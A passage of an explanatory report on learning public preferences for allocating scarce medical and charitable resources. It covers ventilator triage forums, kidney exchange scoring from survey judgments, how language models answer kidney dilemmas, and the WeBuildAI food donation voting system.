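Chen and colleagues add a threshold, c, beyond which curing more of a group earns nothing:

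Reward = sum over groups of weight × (share cured or c, whichever is smaller)

Suppose the threshold is 40% for caregivers and 90% for the elderly. Caregivers still have priority at first. Once 40% of them are cured, curing another 10% adds nothing, while curing another 10% of the elderly still adds 0.2, so the elderly then take priority.

Fixed weights would misrepresent a respondent who thinks this way. Suppose she favours caregivers in ten questions set early in the epidemic and the elderly in ten set later, with equal gains at stake each time. A Bradley–Terry model with fixed weights would give the two groups the same weight and predict a 50% chance of either answer to all twenty questions. Its predictions would be the same as for someone who answered at random, even though she followed one rule throughout.

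On average, the respondents' fitted priorities shifted. Caregivers came first when few people had been cured, but the elderly and people who had followed health advice gained ground as more were cured. Military personnel began slightly ahead of two other groups but soon fell to last. Chen and colleagues use the average only as an illustration and do not endorse averaging as a way to decide.

The evidence is thin. The researchers had 33 respondents, too few to establish statistical significance. They tested accuracy on simulated respondents built to follow the threshold formula, which shows that the method can recover such preferences but not that real people have them. For the real respondents, they compared the fitted priorities with the written reasons and found them broadly consistent. *Modeling and Learning Dynamic Moral Judgments towards Allocations in High-stakes Domains* (Chen, Williams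 and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, uses the same kind of reward function.

The threshold formula also captures only part of what people might mean by history. It counts the share of each group cured so far, but not how long the group waited or how many of its members died, although respondents saw projected deaths. Somebody who thinks a neglected group deserves compensation would need a different formula. But regardless of the experiment, a score based only on the patients now waiting cannot reflect the view that one group has received enough for now.

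### Forums and questionnaires compared

| | Maryland forums | Johnston and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 324 volunteers, lay and professional | 193 online workers, mostly young and white | 33 online workers |
| Time per person | 4 to 5 hours | 6.5 minutes on average | 20 questions, each with a written reason |
| Reasons exchanged | With other participants and experts | None | Written for the researchers only |
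| Change of mind | 122 people on reallocation | Not measured | Priorities shifted with the share cured |
| Minority views on record | In notes and in survey results by race | In individual answers, without reasons | In individual weights and written reasons |
| Usable output | Broad principles, which experts turned into points | A recommended policy for each person | Weights and thresholds for each person |

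Preference learning takes far less of the public's time. Johnston and colleagues' respondents spent about 21 hours in total, while forum participants spent at least 1,300. Preference learning also settles details that the forums left open. The Maryland participants never discussed whether a likely death within a year should count for three points or two, so the experts had to pick a number.

The forums' main advantage is that officials could see why people held their views. The Maryland experts could reject arguments about who deserved to live because the note-takers had written them down. One respondent in Chen and colleagues' study placed the elderly below essential workers partly because they would probably "provide less" to society in future. A computer that receives only people's choices cannot distinguish a low weight for the elderly based on that judgment of social worth from one based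 on a belief that older people have already had their share of life.

These studies don't show that discussion leads to different priorities from a questionnaire, because they asked different people different questions. A fair test would draw one random sample, assign half to forums and half to pairwise choices about the same policies, and compare the results. It would also need to separate the effect of learning facts from that of hearing other people's arguments. Two South Korean workshops on health insurance came closer to separating these effects. *A Critical Assessment of the Two Previous Public Deliberation Workshops* describes how the organisers surveyed lay participants before an information session, after it, and after a debate.

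Researchers can also collect reasons without a forum. For *Understanding citizens' preferences for prioritising patients*, Reindersma, van Alphen and Reckers-Droog (2026) interviewed people in the Netherlands and had them think aloud about who should get scarce surgery. Such interviews reveal the reasons behind a choice, but not whether those reasons would withstand an argument with someone who disagreed.

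### Disabled people's objections

The Maryland team recorded participants' race, income, religion and politics, but not whether they were disabled, so the results do not show how many disabled people took part or whether they disagreed with the rest. The 2017 proposal then included several features that disability organisations later challenged in other states. It excluded people with an "advanced and irreversible neurologic event or condition", listed untreatable neuromuscular disease among the conditions worth three extra points, and did not adjust SOFA for existing disabilities.

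Patient D, the alert person with cerebral palsy in the earlier pneumonia example, would have had a chance at a ventilator that depended heavily on how the triage team interpreted the rules. D's SOFA score of 7 falls in Maryland's top tier, and cerebral palsy would not make death likely within a year. D would therefore have tied with C at one point each, and a lottery would probably have decided between them. But a triage team that read the neurological exclusion broadly could have refused D a ventilator.

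Disability and ageing organisations could comment in 2020 only because the ethics committees' working group arranged a meeting with the hospital systems. Further talks led to a revised plan, the Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network's *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2022). It replaced survival for a year with survival to hospital discharge, dropped age as a tie-breaker, and let patients keep their own ventilators. For patients who had difficulty speaking, staff would count only the eye score on the coma scale and assume the best score for speech and movement. That would lower D's SOFA score from 7 to 5, the same as C's.

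Respondents in the online studies could not have expressed the same objections through their choices. Johnston and colleagues' policies used only age and waiting time, and the outcomes shown to respondents did not distinguish disabled patients from others. Chen and colleagues included a medically vulnerable group, but defined it by illnesses and other conditions that raise the risk of infection. A respondent could have protested in the box for written reasons, but the fitted weights depended only on the choices.

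Adding disability to the feature list would help, but how the question presents it also matters. *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* reports that British respondents generally opposed setting priorities by cost-effectiveness when this gave disabled people lower priority. The example was cataract surgery, so the finding may not apply to ventilators. Still, it suggests that someone could prefer the policy that saves the most years of life and then reject it after learning how it affects disabled patients. Designers could check for this by showing respondents the consequences of their weights and letting them revise their answers.

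Even then, disabled respondents would be a minority in any representative sample, and the majority's answers could outweigh theirs in a formula fitted to everyone's. The Maryland organisations did not have to win a vote, because the hospital systems wanted their agreement to a single statewide plan and the organisations could withhold it until the plan changed.

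## Kidney allocation weights learned from lay judgments

The online ventilator studies fitted separate weights for each respondent and left open how a hospital would combine them. *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) combined the answers of 289 people into one score for each type of kidney patient and built the scores into a program that matches patients with donors. The researchers ran the program only on simulated patients and did not recommend using their scores on real ones. Other researchers have since tested whether people's answers to such questions are firm enough to support a score.

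### How a kidney exchange works

Someone who needs a kidney may have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The type A patient can swap donors with only one of them, because each donor gives only one kidney. Either swap allows two transplants and leaves one type B patient waiting.

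Real exchanges also arrange longer swaps, and chains that start with a donor who wants nothing in return. Surgeons do all the operations in a swap at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. There are too many possible combinations for people to compare, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use computer programs.

The basic program looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Often several sets are equally large, as in the example, and the exchange needs a way to break the tie. Most exchanges attach weights to the possible transplants. Committees set these weights by methods that Freedman and colleagues describe as ad hoc and often opaque.

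### Choosing the features

In the ventilator studies, researchers decided which facts respondents would see. Freedman and colleagues instead first asked 100 workers on Mechanical Turk to list four facts about patients that morally ought to count in allocating kidneys and four that ought not to. Respondents listed age 80 times as a fact that should count and 10 times as one that should not. The figures were 53 and 5 for health behaviour such as diet and drinking, 44 and 9 for general health, 18 and 5 for having dependents, and 9 and 4 for a criminal record. The researchers kept age, health behaviour and general health. Most respondents did not consider race acceptable, so the researchers left it out of the score.

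Respondents had some control over the feature list, but less than it seems. The instructions gave age as their example answer, which the researchers admit probably raised the number of people who named it. The question was also open-ended, so people listed only what came to mind. The researchers suggest that 30 people might have accepted criminal record as a feature if asked about it directly.

The researchers then had to turn broad categories into specific facts. Age became 30 or 70, health behaviour became one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and general health became either no other major problem or skin cancer in remission. A respondent who took health behaviour to mean exercise therefore ended up supporting a penalty for alcohol.

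The Age Discrimination Act and HHS's objection to Oregon's ranking of alcoholic cirrhosis suggest that weighting patients by either age or alcohol use would attract legal scrutiny in the United States.

### The eight scores

Three features with two values each make eight types of patient, and eight types make 28 pairs. A new group of 289 Mechanical Turk workers saw all 28 pairs and chose who should get a single kidney each time. They earned $1 and took seven minutes on average. Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 answers. They wrote it in a slightly different form from the one given earlier in this report, with scores that are always positive:

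P(A chosen over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

The two forms are equivalent because p is the exponential of the earlier score r. The most preferred patient type gets a score of 1. The last column of the table shows how the scores changed each type's chance of a transplant in simulations.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score | Chance of a transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no other problem | 94.0% | 1.000 | Higher |
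| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | Higher |
| 30, heavy drinker, no other problem | 63.2% | 0.103 | Higher |
| 70, light drinker, no other problem | 56.1% | 0.070 | Lower |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | Lower |
| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | Lower |
| 70, heavy drinker, no other problem | 23.6% | 0.011 | Lower |
| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | Lower |

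The scores predict, for example, that 1 / (1 + 0.236), or 81%, of people would choose the first patient over the second.

The researchers also fitted a simpler version in which each drawback multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor. The published scores for this version seem to contain a mistake. The 30-year-old heavy drinker scores 0.291 and the 30-year-old with past cancer scores 0.132, so a 30-year-old with both drawbacks should score 0.291 × 0.132 = 0.038. The paper lists 0.089 for that patient and 0.038 for the healthy 70-year-old. The eight scores fall steadily in the order the researchers had numbered the patients, so somebody probably sorted the scores before attaching the labels.

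The simulations did not use these numbers, so the error did no harm. In a live kidney exchange, it would have put young heavy drinkers ahead of young people who had recovered from cancer, the reverse of what respondents wanted. Patients could have discovered the error only if they had all the scores.

### Using the scores to break ties

The adapted program first finds the largest number of transplants possible, ignoring the scores. Then, among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

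Without the first step, the scores would produce results that nobody had voted for. Four 30-year-olds with past cancer score 4 × 0.236 = 0.944 together, less than the 1.000 of a single healthy 30-year-old. A program that maximised the total score would therefore save the healthy patient instead of the other four. The score of 1.000 means only that people nearly always picked this patient when choosing between two patients. Freedman and colleagues had never asked people to choose between groups of different sizes, so they refused to use the scores for such choices.

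They also checked how much the sizes of the scores matter in breaking ties. They kept the order but compressed the scores to run from 1 for the top patient to 0.993 for the bottom one. The program matched almost the same patients as before, so in this setting the survey in effect supplied only a ranking.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, run 20 times with the scores and 20 times without, about 62% of patients got a match either way. Without the scores, each type of patient had roughly this chance of a match, but with them the program matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Freedman later repeated the simulation in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) and found that the three most popular types gained and the other five lost.

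Tie-breaking therefore matters more than the term suggests. Almost all of its effect was on hard-to-match pairs, which have either a type O patient, who can take a kidney only from a type O donor, or a type AB donor, whose kidney suits only a type AB patient. Other pairs had a good chance of a match whatever their score. The tie-breaker could decide whether a 70-year-old with blood type O got a transplant at all.

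Freedman and colleagues present this work as a proof of concept. They say a real exchange would need to consider more than two ages, and that the people judging the cases should be able to ask an expert how skin cancer in remission affects survival. They would also want patients, donors, surgeons and policymakers to help set the weights, but they leave open how to organise this.

### Eighty people out of a hundred

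The next problem would remain even if the respondents were well chosen and well informed. Suppose 100 people choose between a younger and an older patient for one kidney, and 80 choose the younger. The Bradley–Terry fit makes the predicted chance of that choice 80%, using the earlier form of the score:

gap = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

A rule that maximises the score then gives the kidney to the younger patient every time.

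Two different populations could have given these answers. In one, 80 people firmly believe that the young should come first and 20 firmly believe the opposite. In the other, all 100 people are torn, and each would choose the younger patient 80% of the time. The totals are identical, so the fitted gap is 1.39 in both.

A public body would have good reason to treat the two populations differently. In the divided population, the same 20 people lose every time, and a legislature might owe them a compromise or at least an explanation. The torn population has no such minority, and people might make up their minds if they had more information or time.

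Asking each person ten times, rather than once, can separate the two cases. In the divided population, 80 people would choose the younger patient every time and 20 would choose the older every time. In the torn population, most people would choose the younger patient about eight times and the older about twice.

### The same questions for two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another through Prolific, a website for research participants. Participants answered 60 kidney allocation questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, with the layout changed so that people would be less likely to recognise them. Three pairs had an obvious answer, and the other three were meant to divide people.

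In one of the divisive pairs, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese.

The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a pair that favored the patient they chose more often. In the larger study, it was at least 99% on the obvious pairs and between 86% and 88% on the three divisive pairs. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to a divisive question 10% to 18% of the time on average, and some did so much more than others. Answers were less stable when people found a question difficult or took longer to answer it. Very few of the changes were misclicks, because participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice and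 reversed fewer than 2% of them.

These figures help with the 80-to-20 puzzle. Answers to the pair described above split almost evenly, 53% to 47%. If every participant had been equally torn, each person's more frequent answer would have made up only about 60% of their answers, but the actual average was 86%. So most of the split came from fairly consistent disagreement between people, and a model that treats the minority's answers as noise misdescribes them.

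The remaining changes still matter for anyone who surveys people only once. Boerstler and colleagues fitted models to each session separately and found that models of the same person from different sessions could make significantly different predictions. They did not test whether the group's overall ranking also changed between sessions.

### People who would rather flip a coin

The 289 respondents had to choose one patient in every pair. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens when people may decline to choose. Two groups answered 15 questions about allocating a kidney between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group of 60 had to pick a patient, while the other, of 62, could also "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney".

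| | Majority's patient | Other patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People who were allowed to flip a coin between two patients did so in 30% of their answers. Ignoring the coin flips gives the majority's patient 89% of the votes, and counting each flip as half a vote for each patient gives 77%. Neither matches the 83% that patient got from the group that had to choose. Either method would be an easy way to convert flips into votes if people had flipped the coin only because the patients seemed equal. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who would have flipped a coin sided with the majority when forced to choose.

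Both differences were statistically significant, but the test pools 1,830 answers from only 122 people. One person's answers are not independent of one another, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with 1,830 independent answers.

McElfresh and colleagues list several reasons why people might not want to choose. The patients may seem too similar, or both may seem to deserve the kidney, or neither. Each may be better in one respect and worse in another. Some people also don't want to "play god". The researchers turned most of these reasons into formulas that give a score to each of the three responses, with the chance of a response proportional to the exponential of its score. In the version based on similarity, choosing the younger patient scores d, choosing the older one scores −d, and the coin has a fixed score. If d is 0.69 and the coin scores 0.41, the exponentials are 2, 0.5 and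 1.5, so:

Younger patient: 2 / 4 = 50%

Older patient: 0.5 / 4 = 12.5%

Coin: 1.5 / 4 = 37.5%

People who choose still favour the younger patient by four to one, as in the 80-to-20 example, but more than a third of the population now declines to choose. In the version based on conflict, people can be likely to flip a coin even when one patient is much better overall, because that patient is worse on a single feature. The two versions call for different policies, since drawing lots can be fair when two patients seem alike, whereas a conflict between two serious claims may be a reason to send the case to a committee.

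### Reasons that a weighted sum leaves out

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports 2024 interviews in which 20 Americans discussed which facts should matter in allocating kidneys and explained their choices between patients. Some participants gave patients points for each favourable fact, much as a fitted score does. Others ignored most of the facts to make the decision manageable.

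Half of the participants treated at least one fact in a way that a weighted sum cannot reproduce, for instance by counting it only beyond some threshold. Suppose someone thinks it matters whether a patient has children but not how many. A weighted sum has to value the third child as much as the first, so it will be wrong about one or the other. Six of the 20 lacked confidence in some of their answers, and some of them said more information might change their decision. Four participants made the changes of mind mentioned earlier.

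Of the 20 volunteers, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. Answers from so few volunteers are weak evidence of how common each view is among the public, but they show that people can answer questions about kidney allocation without agreeing to let a computer act on the answers alone.

### Whether better methods solve the problem

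An old reply to unstable answers is that averaging cancels out the inconsistency. If 100 people each favour the younger patient 80% of the time, and their answers vary independently, a majority will almost never favour the older one. Freedman and colleagues note that their method fits a tradition that treats voting as a way to estimate an underlying truth. On that view, more voters give a better estimate.

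The reply works for clear majorities but less well for close questions, since 100 people who each lean 53 to 47 would produce a majority for the other patient about one time in four. It also assumes that errors are random, but the coin experiment suggests that undecided people lean towards one side. Above all, averaging cannot resolve a real disagreement. If 20 people firmly hold that older patients should come first, a larger sample will only measure the size of that minority more exactly.

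Better models can capture some of the complexity that a weighted sum misses. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of model that can represent thresholds and combinations of features. They used data from two studies with repeated sessions, one with 30 people and the other with 80. The models correctly predicted between 86% and 92% of the answers held back for testing. A separate model for each person usually did slightly better than one model for everybody. Adding information about the stability of people's answers changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and sometimes lowered it.

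Those figures may be too high. Most pairs were random combinations of features, so many probably had an obvious answer, and pairs repeated in every session could appear in both the training and the test data. Accuracy is also the wrong measure for this purpose. In the 80-to-20 example, a model that always answers "younger" is right 80% of the time in both populations, so its accuracy can't show whether the other 20% have a claim to be heard.

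Freedman tried to give respondents with minority views some influence over the outcome. The original program always put the healthy 30-year-old light drinker ahead of the heavy drinker, although some respondents had chosen the heavy drinker. Freedman instead estimated how people's weights vary around the average. Each time a patient and donor joined the exchange, the new program drew a set of weights from this distribution and used it to value the donor's possible transplants. Popular types of patient still did better overall, but an unusual draw sometimes put another type first.

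Freedman judged the results by each matched patient's rank under the drawn weights, from 1 for the best of the eight types to 8 for the worst. The median rank was 3.24 with drawn weights, 3.66 with a single set of scores and 4.06 with no scores. All three programs matched about 62% of patients. The comparison favours the new method, though, because its program optimised for the same drawn weights that were used to grade it.

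In the 80-to-20 example, this kind of draw would give the older patient roughly a 20% chance. Some people will find that fairer than no chance. Others will object that a patient's life should not depend on whose opinion the computer happened to pick, and that a plain lottery would at least treat the two patients equally. The survey cannot settle this, because nobody asked the respondents how to handle their disagreements.

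Adding an "undecided" option is the easiest improvement. It stops designers from counting reluctant answers as firm ones, and it shows which cases people find hard. A program could then apply the scores only where most people had a definite view and use a lottery or a committee for the rest. But the designers would still have to ask people why they were undecided, and someone would have to choose how much indecision is enough to set the scores aside. Other proposed remedies are to weight respondents to match a population, or to ask about the results of a whole policy instead of two patients.

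### Language models given the same dilemmas

Doctors and patients already consult large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on medical questions. Researchers have therefore given these models the kidney dilemmas and compared their answers with people's.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 14 questions from earlier research on people, 60 times each. The models' choices mostly matched people's in putting younger patients and lighter drinkers first. When two patients differed only in their number of dependents, most people chose the one with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent.

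The researchers also gave the models the 28 pairs that the 289 respondents had answered. People gave more weight to age than to drinking, but age did not always decide their choices. Many models gave more weight to drinking, and some decided by one feature alone. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. On the repeated pairs from the two-week study, the models matched people in obvious cases but often went against the human majority when people disagreed.

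The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across the 14 questions, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's. A single person is also fairly consistent, but Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model with a whole population because a hospital system would query the same model again and again. That is a good reason for concern, since if many hospitals used one model, it would be as if a single respondent with fixed views had answered for all of them.

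When the researchers added the option to flip a coin, the models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller open models, training them further on examples of the desired behaviour. They used 3,960 answers from 132 people and tested the models on another 1,320 answers from the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77% accuracy when people had to choose, and from 45% to 66% when they could flip a coin instead. A decision tree, a much simpler model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78% and 64% without a language model.

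Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. A hospital that used these flips to decide which cases needed a human would refer many of the wrong cases for review.

In August 2026 a second study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), reported an apparently opposite result. It tested 12 newer models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 versions in total. The scenarios were adapted from earlier research with human participants. In them, one patient had harmed their own health, for example by drinking heavily or smoking, and the other had not. The models rated the first patient's responsibility for the behaviour almost the same as people did, with an average of 4.43 on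 a five-point scale, compared with 4.42 for people.

Most people (67.6%) gave the kidney to the patient who had not harmed their own health, and most of the rest chose at random. Models with extended reasoning gave it to that patient only 9.4% of the time, and models without it 24.7%. Most model versions chose a random draw nearly every time. The models also rated deciding by past behaviour as unfair, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while people averaged 3.9.

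Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient who had not harmed their own health. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but gave the kidney to the other patient in about 20% of cases, compared with 3.2% for people.

The models were also more lenient than people when the patient could not have known about the health risk. Models without extended reasoning gave the other patient 37% of the kidneys when the risk was known and 13% when the patient had no access to the information, while people's judgments hardly changed.

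Hosseini and colleagues found that the wording of the random option did not explain the contrast with the earlier coin-flip result. They attribute the contrast to the scenario. In the earlier questions, the patients differed in age, drinking and dependents, which gave the models a basis for choosing. Here the patients differed only in past behaviour, which the models' written reasoning usually mentioned but disregarded for the sake of equal treatment. So choosing at random can express a definite principle. Some people who chose the coin in the 2020 experiment may also have done so on principle, in which case a designer who recorded them as undecided would have misread them.

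It is far from clear that the models should be corrected to match people. Hosseini and colleagues point out that there is no consensus that past behaviour should affect who gets treatment. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on the human answers would teach it to put heavy drinkers and smokers last. If the hospital used the model unchanged, it would adopt a principle of equal treatment that came from a company's training process. A transplant authority would have to decide for itself whether past behaviour counts, and then test whether the model follows that decision.

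## Sharing out donated food by learned votes

The kidney study pooled everyone's answers into one set of scores. Another method is to model each person's judgment separately and have the models vote on every case. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) designed such a system with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food from shops and other donors. They argue that an algorithm gains legitimacy when the people it affects help build it.

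When a donor calls, one of the charity's dispatchers picks a food pantry, shelter or other organisation to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to reduce the dispatchers' workload and share the food more fairly. But donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so a rule that keeps volunteers' drives short can leave poorer areas with less.

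### Building a model of each person

The features came from Lee, Kim and Lizarondo's *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (2017), an earlier study of what the charity's donors, recipients, volunteers and staff considered fair. From the factors these participants suggested, the researchers chose those that were mentioned most often and had reliable data. These were travel time, the type of food, the number of clients an organisation serves, the poverty, income and food access of its clients' neighbourhood, and how recently and how often it had received donations. The researchers left out the type of organisation because it might hint at clients' race, gender or age.

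The charity emailed its contacts to find participants, and the researchers selected 8 from recipient organisations, 6 volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and 6 from donors. The charity's three matching staff brought the total to 23 voters. All but one of the participants were white.

Each participant spent an hour looking at 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of recipients and choosing one from each pair. The researchers fitted a weight for each feature with the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry that assumes the random variation in people's judgments follows a bell curve. In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their fitted models.

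Fifteen participants reached the last step, where they compared the fitted model with the rule they had written, without knowing which was which. They saw graphs of the weights and every case, out of 50 new pairs, where the two models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own answers. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule.

For the 14 people with complete data, the fitted models correctly predicted 83% of the new answers on average, and the written rules 78%. But the fitted models' accuracy ranged from 94% for one pantry employee to 56% for one volunteer, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some of the errors may reflect people's own inconsistency, which the kidney studies also found.

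People did not always choose the model that best matched their answers. The director of a shelter and food pantry picked his written rule, which matched 76% of his answers, over a fitted model that matched 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles and not from case-by-case reactions. One of the charity's staff found that comparing pairs made her think about daily logistics, while her written rule favoured poorer areas. She chose the fitted model because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice. Both models came from her sincere answers, so the way she was asked partly determined which values her vote would reflect.

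### The vote on each donation

When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all the eligible recipients. The Borda count then turns ranks into points. With m recipients, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. Suppose three voters rank a pantry, a shelter and an after-school club:

| Voter | Pantry | Shelter | Club |
|---|---|---|---|
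| Charity employee | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Volunteer | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Recipient organisation | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total, one vote each | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total, Pittsburgh weights | 111 | 86 | 70 |

The shelter wins if all voters count equally. In Pittsburgh, though, the charity's staff had 46 of every 100 votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. With those weights the pantry wins, and it would still win if the donors also voted and ranked the shelter first and the pantry last.

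The participants set these weights themselves, in a workshop and later interviews. All but one thought that a group's influence should depend on its role, and the researchers averaged their proposals. Thirteen of 15 gave the most weight to the charity's staff, who run the service and know it best. Members of each group shared its votes equally, so an employee had about 15 votes, a recipient organisation 3 and a donor just under 2. The charity kept almost half the power over a rule meant to correct its own dispatchers' habits. The participants had agreed to this, but they were a small group. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a budgeting scheme in which the community sets such weights by online vote before the algorithm runs.

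The researchers chose the Borda count partly because it tolerates errors in the models. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) compares it with rules based on majorities. With 100 voters and ten recipients, for example, 55 voters might rank the pantry first and the shelter second, while 45 rank the shelter first and the pantry last. A majority prefers the pantry, but if the models wrongly swap the top two recipients for 11 of the 55, the majority switches to the shelter, 56 to 44. Under Borda, the shelter wins either way, by 845 points to 495 without the errors and by 856 to 484 with them.

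Kahng and colleagues prove that if two recipients' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent. If every model lacks the same important feature, they may all err in the same direction, and adding voters won't help. A stable result also isn't necessarily right. In the example, the errors don't change the Borda result because it already favoured the shelter without them, against the wishes of 55 voters.

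The votes were advisory, and the dispatcher made the final choice. The software showed the dispatcher the top twelve recipients, with each one's Borda score, its average rank in each group and the features on which it stood out.

### Results on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the 23 models on 1,760 donations that the charity received between March and August 2018, and compared the results with what dispatchers had done. The Gini index in the table measures inequality between organisations. It is 0 if all receive the same number of donations and 100 if one receives everything.

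| Measure | Dispatchers | Learned votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median income in recipients' areas | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance per donation | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system spread the food much more evenly and directed it to slightly poorer areas, without longer drives. But a random draw among eligible recipients had a Gini index of 32, so votes were not needed to spread the food more evenly. The researchers did not test a simple formula with weights set by staff, which might have done as well. The index is based on donations per organisation, not per person fed, although participating organisations served anywhere from 20 to 500 people a month.

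The simulation checked only whether a recipient was open and took that type of food. Real dispatchers also had to find a recipient willing to accept the donation, so part of the improvement might disappear in practice.

### Fairness and trust

All the participants said that the charity's concern for fairness and its inclusion of several groups made them see the algorithm and the charity as fairer and more trustworthy. One volunteer called the process "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk". Eight participants came to view the charity more favourably, some because they had discovered how hard the choices were. One of the charity's employees had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but saw from their models that many did not.

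One volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, the factors that mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair because many people had built it, but she couldn't tell whether the others had taken as much care over their models as she had. Her loss of trust was reasonable, since the disagreement she saw in the models was real.

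These interviews are limited evidence of wider trust. The researchers who built the system conducted them, without a comparison group, and the interviewees had volunteered and stayed with the project. One donor trusted the algorithm because he had come to know the researchers, which most of the 380 eligible recipient organisations could not do. Almost everyone liked having a dispatcher make the final choice, so their approval does not extend to a system that decides alone.

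### Whether the charity used it

There is no public evidence that the learned votes ever went into regular use. In 2019 Lee and colleagues described field deployment as their next step. They had connected the tool to the charity's software, but participants tried it on a researcher's laptop. In a spring lecture at Harvard, Ariel Procaccia (2026), one of the researchers, still presented only the tests on past donations. The University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* page lists the work as continuing research on how to scale the method.

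The charity does use a simpler tool, developed from research with Min Kyung Lee, the lead researcher. Food Rescue Hero, the platform that supplies the tool, describes it in *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* as a ranked list called Suggested Nonprofits. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or haven't received a donation for a while. Dispatchers still decide where the food goes. The account doesn't mention individual models or voting.

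The charity's staff also weighted distance and time since the last donation most heavily in 2019. The tool does not yet use data on food insecurity, which Food Rescue Hero says is missing for some areas its partners serve. The factors that mattered most to the dissatisfied volunteer had more influence in the experiment than they have in the current tool.

The charity has been willing to adopt other research. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* reports a randomised trial there of an algorithm that chooses which volunteers to notify. Raman, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *RescueLens* that the charity has also used a language model to sort volunteers' feedback since May 2025. However, such projects often stop before deployment. Only two of the 14 partnerships between AI teams and community organisations in *Come to us first* (2024) reached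 that stage.

### Whether participation made it legitimate

Lee and colleagues call a policy legitimate when the people it governs have good reason to support it. The charity already had the right to decide where its donations went, and the votes made its procedure fairer and more open. Several conditions in Pittsburgh made this easier than it would be in a hospital.

The charity is voluntary and depends on its donors, drivers and recipients, any of whom can leave if they dislike the rule. All three groups helped build the rule. Mistakes are also usually reversible, because a pantry that misses one carload can move up the list for the next, whereas a patient refused a ventilator may have no later chance. Finally, 15 participants could inspect a model of their own judgment, see where it went wrong and choose a replacement, which respondents in the kidney study could not do.

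The people who eat the food had no vote. The researchers said they left these clients out because clients generally knew nothing about how food rescue worked and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the pantries and shelters represented them instead. One of the 23 models was for an animal shelter employee. The case for legitimacy is therefore weakest for the people with the most at stake, although the researchers planned to include clients later.

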